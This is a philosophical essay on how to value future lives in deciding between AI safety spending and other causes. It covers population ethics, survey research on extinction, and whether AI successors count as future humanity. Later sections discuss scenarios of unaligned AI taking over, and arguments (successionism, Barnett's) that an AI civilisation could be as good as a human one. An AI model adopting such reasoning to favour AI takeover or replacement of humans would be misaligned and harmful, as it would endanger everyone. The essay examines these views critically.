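On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, so extra happy lives add value. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Suppose that extinction kills 8 billion people and prevents 10^16 lives, Bostrom's figure for a future spent entirely on Earth. If each death counts as the loss of one life, the loss is 8 billion lives on the strict person-affecting view and slightly more than 10^16 on the total view, about 1.25 million times as many. No plausible dispute about the cost of research or the effect of a grant would change the result as much.

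The best-known objection to the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Suppose one world has ten billion people whose lives are as good as those of the luckiest people today, each with a well-being of 100. Their total well-being is one trillion. A second world has two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a well-being of 1. Their total is two trillion, so on the total view the second world is better. However good the lives in the first world are, on the total view a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better.

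Rejecting the total view does not dispose of the problem, because Parfit also reached the same conclusion by steps that seem harmless one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out the argument, which runs as follows with numbers added:

1. In world A, ten billion people live at 100.
2. World A+ contains the same people and ten billion others who live at 60, across an ocean that nobody has crossed. The extra people have good lives and affect no one else, so A+ does not seem worse than A.
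3. In world B, all twenty billion people live at 81. B has a higher total than A+, a higher average (81 against 80) and no inequality, so it seems better than A+.
4. B is therefore better than A, although everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A.

Repeating these steps eventually leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living. To avoid this result, we have to say that adding happy people can make things worse, that B is not better than A+, or that "better than" does not carry over from one comparison to the next. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) stress in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that the problem arises for anyone who thinks welfare matters at least when other things are equal, not only for utilitarians. Some philosophers have decided that the conclusion is not repugnant, or that nearly every credible theory implies some version of it.

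The repugnant conclusion weakens the case against extinction less than it weakens the total view, because funding AI safety doesn't require choosing between a small population with excellent lives and a huge one with drab lives. A donor could reject the total view and still think it terrible if trillions of excellent lives never happened. The strength of the case against extinction would then depend on which view the donor adopts instead.

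### Other ways of adding up lives

One alternative sets a critical level and counts each life by how far its well-being is above or below that level. If the level is 10, each person in the drab world counts as −9, and the view avoids the repugnant conclusion. But if people in the far future live at 60, each of them still counts as 50, and the loss of 10^16 such lives is still astronomical. The view also leads to what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to create one tormented person than a larger number of people whose lives are worth living. One life of torment at −100 counts as −110, while thirteen lives at 1 count as −117 in total.

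On a variable value view, extra happy lives add less and less value as the population grows, so their total value never passes a ceiling, much as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2. This undercuts the calculation, because most of the 10^16 lives would add almost no value. But suffering has no plausible ceiling. A million people with wonderful lives and one person in misery seem to make a good world. If we keep multiplying both groups by the same number, the value of the happy lives levels off while the badness of the misery keeps growing, and the world eventually counts as bad even though the proportions never changed. Parfit concluded that we have to give up the ceiling on the value of happy lives.

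The average view ranks outcomes by average well-being. Parfit objects to it with a case of near-extinction. A disease makes almost everyone in the world sterile, and French scientists can produce only enough of the antidote for France. The French are slightly worse off without the rest of the world, but they were the best-off people to begin with, so the average rises when everyone else disappears. On the average view this is an improvement. The view also makes the value of having a child today depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since their lives are part of the average.

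Someone who accepts these consequences of the average view may still not escape the astronomical numbers, because the average also includes everyone our choice does not affect, such as past humans and animals. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) make this point in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. They describe ten billion people with a well-being of 1. If only these people count, the average view ranks doubling their well-being above creating any number of new people at 1.5. If we add a quadrillion (10^15) past creatures whose well-being averages zero, doubling the well-being of the ten billion raises the average by about 0.00001, while creating a trillion new people at 1.5 raises it by about 0.0015, or 150 times as much.

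Tarsney and Thomas prove that as this background population grows, the average view comes to agree with a critical-level view whose threshold is the background population's average welfare. The size of this effect in practice depends on whether animals count. Only about a hundred billion humans have lived so far, so if only humans count, a future of 10^16 people is far larger than the background population, and the average view keeps most of its resistance to large numbers. If past mammals, birds and fish also count, the average view loses much of that resistance.

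A donor who wants to avoid the conclusion that the stakes are astronomical must do more than reject the total view. The surest way is to deny that creating happy people makes the world better at all.

### Making happy people

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes the Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this denial: we are in favour of "making people happy" but neutral about "making happy people". The idea fits how most of us think about families. A couple who decide against having children have not let down the children they might have had, and no one exists who could complain. On a strict person-affecting view, the same is true of humanity. Extinction would be a catastrophe for the eight billion people it killed, but the 10^16 possible future people would not count.

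The strongest objection is the non-identity problem. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had conceived a month later, someone else would have been born. Parfit compares two women. The first is pregnant and has an illness that will disable her child unless she takes a simple treatment. The second is not yet pregnant and has an illness that will disable any child she conceives now, but she could wait a few months and have a healthy child. Most people think both women have the same kind of reason to act. But if the second woman doesn't wait, her choice is worse for no one as long as her child's life is worth living, and the child has no grounds for complaint, because waiting would have produced a different child.

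A society's policies can affect which people come to exist. Parfit imagines a community that uses up its natural resources, making life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who live in the depleted world would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources. On a strict person-affecting view, the community has not wronged them.

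Any large grant will change who is alive in a few centuries, so the same reasoning applies to it. A donor who adopts the strict view to avoid the argument about extinction therefore also loses the ordinary reasons to leave distant generations a stable climate or decent institutions. This is a serious drawback, and most people who adopt the view probably do not notice it.

One repair is to say that we can wrong people without making them worse off, for instance by knowingly creating them in conditions nobody should have to endure. This would make the depletion policy wrong without making extinction wrong, since extinction leaves nobody to wrong. Many readers will find this attractive because it gives us strong duties to whoever will exist but no duty to ensure that anyone does.

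But the view that creating people is neutral is hard to hold consistently. Suppose we could leave a possible child unborn, create her with a well-being of 50, or create her with a well-being of 80. If creating her is neutral, each life is exactly as good an outcome as no life, so the two lives are equally good. But the life at 80 is better, and better for her. The philosopher John Broome rejected the neutrality intuition on similar grounds. Its defenders can answer that the outcomes with and without the child are incomparable rather than equal. A donor who accepts this answer cannot say that extinction is no worse for preventing future lives, only that those missing lives do not settle the question either way.

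Parfit (2017) eventually chose a different solution, arguing in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* that being brought into existence with a good life can benefit a person. The second woman then has a reason to wait, because the healthy child would receive a greater benefit. But on this view each of the 10^16 lives also counts as a benefit, which restores most of the astronomical stakes.

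### Why happiness and misery seem different

Most people who feel neutral about creating happy lives are not neutral about creating miserable ones. If a couple knew that any child of theirs would live a short life of unrelieved pain, almost everyone would consider the child's suffering a strong reason not to conceive. Few would consider a child's future happiness a comparable reason to conceive. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry.

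The philosopher Johann Frick argues that we have reason to make sure that any person we create has a good life, but no reason to create people merely so that good lives occur. He compares this to promising. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. On his view, we would break the standard that the people we create should have good lives if we created someone whose life was miserable, but not if we created no one.

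The asymmetry implies that humanity's survival could be worse than its extinction. Suppose that one in a million of the 10^16 future lives would be miserable and everyone else would be glad to be alive. That makes ten billion miserable lives, more than the number of people whom extinction would kill today. If misery counts against the future and happiness does not count in its favour, survival is the worse outcome. Parfit considered an even better future, with ten billion people whose lives are worth living for each one who suffers, and found it implausible that this could be worse than no future people.

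A defender can reply that happy lives may offset miserable ones but add no value beyond that. This removes the case for extinction, but it also implies that a future with only happy lives would be no better than an empty planet, which returns to Narveson's position.

### Valuing humanity without counting lives

Someone who rejects all this arithmetic may still think human extinction would be a disaster beyond the deaths it caused. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live out our natural lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. Scheffler thinks most of us would be deeply dismayed even though the asteroid would not shorten our lives, and that much of what we do would come to seem pointless. There would be little reason, for example, to start a long research programme on cancer. He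 argues that our lives depend more than we usually notice on expecting other people to come after us, because we care about practices, traditions and institutions that existed before us, and valuing such things involves wanting them to last.

In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Frick adds a reason to prevent extinction that does not depend on how survival affects people alive now. He argues that humanity has final value, which means it is valuable for its own sake and not just for the happy lives it contains. Someone who values a language in this way wants it to survive, but does not want it to have as many speakers as possible. Frick can therefore hold that we should prevent extinction while denying that the happiness a child would have is a reason to have the child.

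Whether such reasons support the same spending depends partly on arithmetic. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, while $1 billion of bednets saves about 250,000 lives. For the two to do equal good, preventing extinction must be worth as much as saving 25 billion lives. Eight billion of those are the people alive today, so a donor would have to value humanity's continuation as highly as a further 17 billion lives, a little over twice the present population. That figure is not absurd for someone who shares Frick's view, but neither Frick nor Scheffler supplies a way to arrive at it, and neither could show that a donor who put it at one billion was mistaken.

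The reasons also favour different projects. A donor who follows Frick might fund a refuge where a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe, without caring much how many descendants they had. For a donor who follows Scheffler, a collapse that ended every existing tradition could be nearly as bad as extinction, even if people survived. Neither donor has much reason to give up anything today to raise the chance that humanity settles the galaxy. These reasons support a serious effort against extinction, roughly like the effort a government makes against other disasters, but they do not make every other cause trivial by comparison.

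### May we care less about distant people?

A critic might accept that possible future lives count but deny that they count equally. The simplest way to do this is to discount well-being by a fixed rate for each year of delay. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, notes that if each year's goods are worth 99.99 per cent of the previous year's, our interests outweigh those of people a million years from now by a factor of more than 10^43. But Riedener also uses a thought experiment to argue against such discounting. If the whole universe were going to freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing, you would have no less reason to buy your partner a present for their birthday tomorrow, even though the birthday would be a millennium away.

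Partiality towards people we have relationships with is easier to defend. Parents may put their own children first, and perhaps a generation may favour its near descendants. Riedener accepts this but thinks it does not help critics of the argument. Kinship, gratitude and friendship justify doing more for some people than for strangers, but we still owe strangers a good deal. If future people count as much as living strangers, a grant expected to help a quadrillion of them would still outweigh almost anything else. To block the argument, critics have to show that people in the far future have a weaker claim than strangers alive today.

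Riedener offers two reasons to think so. The first is about authenticity. Leah, a Zen teacher in Melbourne, leads meditations and gives lectures, but she finds sitting still tedious and has never really believed what she teaches. Something is wrong with her life because she organises it around values she does not genuinely appreciate. Riedener thinks we would be like Leah if we cared as much about people in a million years as about our contemporaries. Those future people's friendships, art and virtues will be so unlike ours that we cannot grasp what makes them good. They might enjoy performances in which magnets move around them, or merge with one another as the highest form of friendship. The second reason is that helping such people adds less meaning to our own lives, because our part in the goods they enjoy is remote and indirect, and those goods have so little to do with who we are.

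The argument assumes that a good life consists at least partly of objective goods, such as friendship and achievement, rather than only of pleasure or satisfied desires. It also assumes that far-future lives will be radically different from ours. Riedener acknowledges that both assumptions are controversial, and a longtermist can reject either. If pleasure is what matters, we can appreciate the value of a far-future person's pleasure without knowing what causes it. And goods may change their form but remain recognizable. Early humans could not have imagined friends who meet in a video game, but they knew what it was to want company, and cave painters would have understood something about a modern artist.

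These replies don't answer a deeper version of the complaint, which does not depend on what future lives are like. Temporal neutrality means judging from no particular place in history and giving our own family's interests the same weight as those of unknown beings millions of years away. But a moral reason has to be able to motivate the person who is supposed to act on it, and for most of us that motivation comes from particular attachments. Someone who set all of these aside would find it hard to say why they should act on the resulting judgment.

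The appeal to authenticity explains why many people are unmoved by longtermism, but it is a weaker reason to reject it. Singer's pond argument also implies that we should help people whose lives we barely understand, and the feeling that a donation would be inauthentic is a poor reason not to help a famine victim. How well the donor's own life goes also seems too minor a consideration to decide the fate of billions. Riedener himself thinks we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now, but that we often ought to act for our contemporaries even when longtermist projects would be expected to do more good. This position rejects strong longtermism but is compatible with a large budget for AI safety.

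### Eigenism: counting people by connection

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes a formula for partiality. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, designed it mainly to describe what an artificial mind that can be copied has reason to care about, but applies it to humans too. An agent should maximise

S = Σ c × w

where w is the well-being of each individual and c, between 0 and 1, is how far that individual carries the agent's own "pattern" of memories, values, relationships and projects. An egoist sets c at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else. A utilitarian sets it at 1 for everyone. Hendrycks wants something in between, with high values for a spouse or child and low ones for strangers.

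The formula discounts the future without a fixed yearly rate. Information degrades as people pass it on, so our grandchildren will carry much of our pattern and people a million years from now will carry very little. Hendrycks concludes that we have strong duties to the near future and no duty to "bleed the present dry" for distant strangers. In answer to the non-identity problem, he argues that a society that depletes its resources harms its own continuing pattern, so we do not need to find a particular victim.

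Hendrycks also uses the formula to avoid the repugnant conclusion. In his preferred version, individuals who carry the same piece of information share the credit for it. For example, a community of ten billion people with a well-being of 100 has a score of 100. Suppose that a fifth of its pattern is generic, such as ordinary human biology and language. Now add 990 billion strangers with a well-being of 1 who share only the generic part. The strangers receive 99 per cent of the credit for that fifth, and the score falls to about 80. Adding more of them can never make up for the loss.

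By the same calculation, if the strangers already exist, the community's score rises from 80 to 100 when they die. A rich society could therefore count the disappearance of a poor and distant population as a gain, unless the two had enough distinctive ties to outweigh the effect. Hendrycks says that a stranger's connectedness is low but never zero, and that moral norms help agents with different interests to cooperate, but neither point changes the result. An effective altruist who adopted Eigenism to resist longtermism would also have to give up much of the case for bednets, since a child in a remote village may be less connected to a donor in London than the donor's own great-grandchildren will be.

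### What people think when asked

Philosophers on all sides appeal to what seems obvious, so it helps to know what seems obvious to people outside philosophy. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public to consider Parfit's comparison. In a first survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called human extinction bad. When the researchers asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to Narveson's neutrality.

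For the main experiments, the researchers replaced Parfit's war with an unspecified catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked no catastrophe, the 80 per cent catastrophe and extinction. Those who put them in that order then said which gap was greater. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the gap between the 80 per cent catastrophe and extinction was greater than the gap between no catastrophe and the 80 per cent catastrophe.

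Some participants saw a changed version. In one, the catastrophe struck zebras instead of humans. In another, it made people sterile without killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder to think about long-term consequences, and in a fourth they read that if humanity survived it would enjoy a very long future better than today "in every conceivable way". The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

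| Participants | Standard version | Zebras | Sterility | Long-term reminder | Wonderful future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public (1,251) | 23 | 44 | 47 | 50 | 77 |
| American public (855) | 19 | 35 | 29 | 39 | 67 |
| Oxford students (196) | 37 | – | – | – | 77 |
| People who put existential risk first (71) | 86 | – | – | – | 95 |

Parfit was right about what most people think. The result is stronger than it looks, because lowering the catastrophe's death toll from 99 to 80 per cent should have made people more likely to share his own view. Extinction would then kill 1.6 billion more people than the catastrophe, compared with 80 million more in the original.

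Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and forget the long-term future, and that more of them might agree with Parfit on reflection. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were indeed more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the sterility version suggests that forgetting the future isn't the whole explanation. Nobody dies in it, and the most obvious difference between 80 and 100 per cent sterility is whether humanity has a future, yet most participants still did not find extinction uniquely bad. Telling participants that the future would be wonderful changed their answers much more than reminding them of the long term did, so many of them seem to care about how good the future would be as well as whether there is one. That is consistent with the total view, but also with Parfit's hopes for science, art and justice.

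Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how much priority extinction should have. Their five studies, run between 2022 and 2024, had 2,147 participants in the United States and China. In the three samples asked to judge extinction within about a century, 66 to 70 per cent called it bad, 21 to 27 per cent neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 per cent good. The median American participant put its probability at 5 per cent and the median Chinese participant at 15 per cent.

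When asked about extinction risk alone, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing it should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes. Participants were also asked how likely extinction would have to be for reducing the risk to become the highest priority. The median answer was 30 per cent among Americans and 40 per cent among Chinese participants. Anyone who gave full weight to 10^16 possible lives would have to set a lower threshold.

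The researchers then tried to change people's minds. Before asking some participants about extinction, they asked how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be for preventing it to deserve top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but these participants gave extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than the others did. In another experiment, participants took a 10 to 15 minute course in expected value, and most of them solved the practice problems. Their priorities did not change either, and their median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among people who had not taken the course.

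Coleman and colleagues suggest that such priorities may be fairly fixed, though a short online course is a weak test of whether argument can change them. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, a failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Two of these are close to the concerns of Scheffler and of Parfit's lovers of science and art, and none requires adding up the happiness of people who will never be born.

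## Whether AI or posthuman successors count as future humanity

The arguments about future people mostly concern human beings much like us, as does Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 lives on Earth. But the largest estimates consist almost entirely of digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. Whether such beings count as part of future humanity affects both how many lives are at stake and how much would be lost if AI killed every human, since the AI might leave a population of its own behind.

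### Digital minds in the estimates

Bostrom's figure of 10^23 people for a settled Virgo Supercluster counts only biological humans. To estimate the number of digital minds, he assumed that a civilisation could run 10^42 computer operations a second on the energy of one star, and that a human brain performs at most about 10^17. Each star could then support 10^25 simulated minds, and the supercluster 10^38, which is a quadrillion times the biological figure.

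Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, expects about 10^30 future lives, most of them digital, and 10^28 even on extremely pessimistic assumptions about how likely expansion on this scale is. Newberry counts these in "human-life-equivalents", so readers who see only the total may not realise how little of it is biological.

Bostrom's digital people are simulated humans, with experiences indistinguishable from ours. We can count an AI system built to write software or run a factory among the 10^38 only if we assume that consciousness is what matters and that it can arise in minds designed quite differently from human ones.

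Bostrom defines existential risks as those that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically limit its potential, and such life could include AI or posthuman successors. His *Existential Risks* (2002) also describes a global risk as one that affects humankind "(and our successors)". On Bostrom's definition, an AI that killed everyone but went on to build a flourishing civilisation would have caused human extinction, but perhaps not an existential catastrophe.

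### What changes if AI can inherit the future

An asteroid that killed everyone would leave Earth without a civilisation, but Matthew Barnett points out in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that an AI that did so probably would not. Unaligned AI, meaning AI that does not share human preferences, might settle the galaxy in our place. A donor who holds the total view and counts AI systems as well as humans therefore has to compare a human civilisation with an AI civilisation, rather than with an empty universe.

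Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is that 10^24 people will live if humans stay in control. On that estimate, preventing an AI takeover is worth those lives, plus the lives of the eight billion people the AI would have killed, minus whatever the AI civilisation would have been worth.

| Value of the AI civilisation, compared with the human one | Net gain from preventing the takeover, in lives |
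|---|---|
| Nothing | 10^24 |
| Half | 5 × 10^23 |
| Nine-tenths | 10^23 |
| Equal | 8 × 10^9 |
| A tenth more | −10^23 |

Doubts about whether AI would be conscious do little to weaken the case for AI safety as long as the human future still looks better on average. The large numbers involved magnify even a small difference in value between the two futures. If an AI civilisation would be worth nine-tenths as much as a human one, the stakes are still astronomical. But if it would be worth a tenth more, preventing an AI takeover does astronomical harm, and the deaths of eight billion people count for less than a ten-trillionth of the result.

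For a donor who counts only human beings, the argument doesn't depend on what AI successors would be like, because human extinction would destroy the whole future that donor counts. This excludes the largest population estimates, but on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, which leaves out digital minds and space settlers, AI safety work still costs only $1 per expected life.

### Biological humanity alone

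Barnett uses the term "human species preservationism" for the view that the survival of the human species matters over and above the interests of its members. He rejects this view as speciesist because it assumes from the start that an AI civilisation could not be equally valuable. He adds that someone who held it might delay a cure for ageing by a century, letting billions of people die early, to make extinction one percentage point less likely.

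People can want humanity to survive without thinking that other beings matter less. If humanity has value for its own sake, as Frick argues, then its extinction would be a loss even if something else of value replaced it. This does not explain why extinction would be worse than every other disaster.

The view's boundary is also hard to draw. If humanity's line lasts many millions of years, our biological descendants will eventually belong to another species, and people who settle other planets might edit their genes much sooner. Anyone who counts these descendants as future humanity has to explain why ancestry matters so much. If the reason is that they would inherit our languages and projects, an AI might inherit those too.

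A person can believe that an AI civilisation would be the better outcome and still condemn a takeover, on the grounds that nobody may kill eight billion people to bring it about. If a gang murdered a family and a happier family moved into the house, the murders would still be wrong. Only someone who thinks total well-being settles every question of right and wrong has to give up this objection.

### Heirs to human values

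On a less restrictive view, future humanity includes any beings who carry on what people value, such as friendship, curiosity and fairness, whatever their bodies are made of. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has compared AIs to children, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Parents expect their children to outlive them and live differently, and most do not regard this as a catastrophe.

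Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Barnett quotes, thinks it is misleading to compare AIs to children. People also create corporations, and we could just as realistically picture an "automated PepsiCo" that spreads through the universe pursuing some strange version of profit. On this view, whether we have heirs at all depends on aligning AI with human values.

Barnett answers that developers train AI systems largely on human writing, so even an unaligned system will probably learn many human ideas about what is valuable. He concedes that an AI could learn these ideas without sharing the preferences behind them.

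It is also unclear which human values a successor would have to carry on. Most people eat meat, and most want to leave wild habitats alone even though many wild animals suffer there. Barnett expects that AI aligned with human preferences would mainly serve the consumption of the people alive at the time, who care far more about their own comfort and their families than about filling the universe with happy beings. Alignment alone may therefore not produce the future of art and justice that a donor hopes for.

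### Any beings with good lives

The most inclusive view counts every being with a good life, whatever its origin. It extends the reasoning that led effective altruists to care about distant strangers and then caged hens. If a hen matters because it can suffer, a machine that could suffer would seem to matter too. The idea is older than effective altruism. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, reports that the philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed the "civil rights of robots" in 1964, and traces later work to animal ethics, environmental ethics, law and science fiction as well as to longtermism.

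This view can lead to successionism, the belief that it could be acceptable or good for AI systems to replace humanity. But the best-known successionists argue from evolution instead of well-being. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the Google co-founder Larry Page has called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution", and Sutton has said that "we should not resist succession". This argument is weak because it is only a prediction that one kind of being would outcompete another, and a sufficiently deadly virus could outcompete us too. Successionists have to show that the winners' lives would be worth having, and the appeal to evolution doesn't show that.

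### Would an AI civilisation have good lives?

Barnett gives several reasons to think that unaligned AI could have conscious experiences, including satisfaction. A goal that looks pointless to others can still satisfy whoever pursues it. Wanting a luxury watch is no worthier in itself than wanting to make paperclips, but a person may enjoy getting the watch, and an AI might enjoy making the paperclips. Consciousness has probably evolved more than once, since octopuses and humans both appear to be conscious and their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived over 530 million years ago. Many leading theories also explain consciousness by how the brain processes information, which a computer might copy.

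None of this ensures that the AI systems people build, or the systems those AIs later build, would be conscious. *Digital Minds* accepts that conscious AI may be possible soon, but says the designs that produce consciousness might have little commercial value, in which case conscious machines might exist only as curiosities. An AI that took over would have even less reason to keep consciousness if it did not help. Conscious systems might also be unhappy. A system that worked constantly to avoid failure might feel something like fear, and a galaxy full of such systems would be worse than an empty one.

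Barnett's best argument is that these doubts apply to aligned AI too. Whoever is in control, he argues, most minds will exist because someone wants work done, and whether they are conscious will depend on the cheapest way to do it. If so, human control is no particular reason to expect more happy minds. He concludes that for a strict total utilitarian, work on alignment is plausibly close to neutral. He supports it anyway, mainly because it would benefit people who already exist.

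A commenter on Barnett's essay objects that his argument neglects minds created on purpose because their lives would be good. Suppose that a computer running such minds produces a million times as much well-being as one doing ordinary work. A civilisation that devoted one ten-thousandth of its resources to them would get a hundred times as much well-being from that share as from everything else. The comparison then depends on whether humans or unaligned AIs are more likely to set such a share aside. Barnett replies that few people are total utilitarians and that most show little wish to create extra conscious beings. But a very small minority would be enough if other people let them use a share of the resources. Some humans do want to create such minds, whereas the preferences of an unaligned AI are unknown, and this modestly favours human control. The case for AI safety that rests on astronomical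 numbers needs only a modest advantage, but the usual calculation assumes one without argument by giving the AI civilisation no value.

### Hendrycks's charge against utilitarians at AI companies

In *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), Hendrycks argues that utilitarians at AI companies might accept human extinction, or a real risk of it, for the sake of a universe filled with blissful AIs. He considers them more dangerous than successionists like Sutton because they have more influence and their theory sounds kind.

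Hendrycks imagines that voters decide to limit the power of AI and keep humans in charge. A utilitarian employee might believe that AIs would govern better, or that the decision would deprive them of enormous future happiness. Even without wanting anyone dead, the employee might then release a system capable of taking control because they thought the risk worth taking.

This is right as a claim about moral theory. A total utilitarian who expects the AI civilisation to be better, and who accepts no rule against killing, should prefer it. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one commenter complains that Hendrycks treats an unwelcome conclusion as a refutation, and notes that impartial morality was also unwelcome to slave owners. But unlike abolition, which took away an unjust privilege, extinction would take away everyone's life. Most people can reasonably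 be more confident that this would be wrong than that any theory recommending it is true.

The evidence that people at AI companies think this way is much weaker. Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who estimates that about one in ten people working in AI are at ease with humanity dying out because they expect AI to be morally better than us, and about one in twenty because they expect it to be fitter to survive. These estimates are Critch's impressions, not survey results. People who believe AI will be morally superior also aren't necessarily utilitarians, since they might expect AI to be more honest or more just.

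Other observers also think the group is small. The press report quoted on Slashdot calls indifference to replacement "a niche position" with some influential believers, and the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier says much the same in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. According to the record on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, but he also named two other motives: the desire for money and the fear that somebody else will build the technology first. A developer with either of these ordinary motives may take the same risk of causing human extinction as Hendrycks's utilitarian.

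Hendrycks also lists personal ties. Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The philosopher Amanda Askell, who leads work on the personality of Anthropic's models, was once married to MacAskill. Joe Carlsmith is a clearer example of influence. His *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes his move from the foundation, where he had worked full-time since 2019, to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. People from effective altruism do shape how important AI systems behave. But we can infer little from this about what they would do in Hendrycks's dilemma, and effective altruists need not be utilitarians.

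The published writings Hendrycks cites come closer to supporting the charge. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. But as Hendrycks acknowledges, Davidson was comparing AI with a single human dictator. Someone can fear a dictator more than an AI without preferring AI to democracy. Hendrycks also does not show that either man works at an AI company.

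He also points to a proposal by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, in which digital minds would receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans the rest. If humanity's successors controlled the 10^13 stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the human share would still be a billion stars. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* reports that Shulman and Bostrom's proposals would leave humans with a very high standard of living, and that they favour restricting digital minds' reproduction and designing them to keep stable bargains with humans. The proposal assumes that humans survive and keep their share, though it is fair to ask whether such a small minority could enforce it.

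Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. Their colleagues' public conduct also suggests that they are not generally indifferent to it. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both later took steps to pause training. These actions do not show which moral theory anyone holds, since a utilitarian who wanted happy AIs would also have reason to go slowly.

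That last point is the main answer from effective altruists in the forum discussion. A misaligned system would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, so even someone who wanted a universe of blissful AIs would first have to solve the alignment problem. Another participant replies that a misaligned AI might still be very good at securing its own well-being. Others say that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs may feel nothing, or may suffer. These answers give utilitarians good reason to work on AI safety today, but they would be much weaker if researchers became confident that some AI systems were happy, which is the situation that worries Hendrycks.

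He proposes that the government eventually block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies, whom he calls an "insider threat". That would mean judging employees by their philosophy, based largely on friendships and blog posts. A rule that nobody may release a powerful system alone would guard against these employees and also against those who act out of greed or carelessness.

### Longtermism's transhumanist origins

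Some critics see interest in posthuman successors as the original purpose of effective altruism. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism", the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and ordinary intelligence.

Her history begins with the Extropians, a libertarian subculture that formed around the writer Max More in the 1980s and wanted to speed up radical technologies. By the late 1990s, Bostrom and others found this reputation a handicap and set up new organisations, including the World Transhumanist Association, to win over academics and policymakers. In 2002 the sociologist James Hughes advised transhumanists to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and stress safety, equality and a role for government.

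Transhumanists also used the language of effective giving years before anyone called it effective altruism. In 2002 Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute asked whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else than in helping to create superintelligent AI. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research against ageing, argued in 2006 that a cure would add more healthy years than feeding the hungry. Gleiberman finds the same agenda in later longtermism, including advanced AI, digital minds, space settlement and refuges for surviving a catastrophe. In her account, transhumanists began to emphasise the dangers of these technologies as a form of inoculation, admitting the project's faults early to protect it from attack.

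The continuity of people and projects is well documented, and Bostrom's career alone establishes much of it. The hidden motive is harder to prove, because someone who sincerely believed that superintelligent AI could either end disease or kill everyone would also both promote the technology and warn about it. Gleiberman counts warnings as a way of promoting AI, so almost nothing a longtermist said about safety could count against her reading. Effective altruism also had other roots, in Singer's essay on famine and GiveWell's search for good charities.

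Her history does give donors a reason to be careful. If a group wanted superintelligent AI and space settlement before it had a moral argument for giving them priority, the argument may appeal partly because of its conclusion. That is a good reason to be suspicious of numbers that rest on the group's own judgement, such as the effect of a billion dollars on the risk from AI, but not a reason to reject a valid step in the argument.

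### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue more broadly that a set of ideologies descended from the twentieth-century eugenics movement motivated companies to pursue artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task. They make this argument in a 2024 paper, which DAIR, Gebru's research institute, introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023, and DAIR's page *TESCREAL* lists the ideologies as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superintelligent AI to transform the world, and cosmists want minds to spread through the universe.

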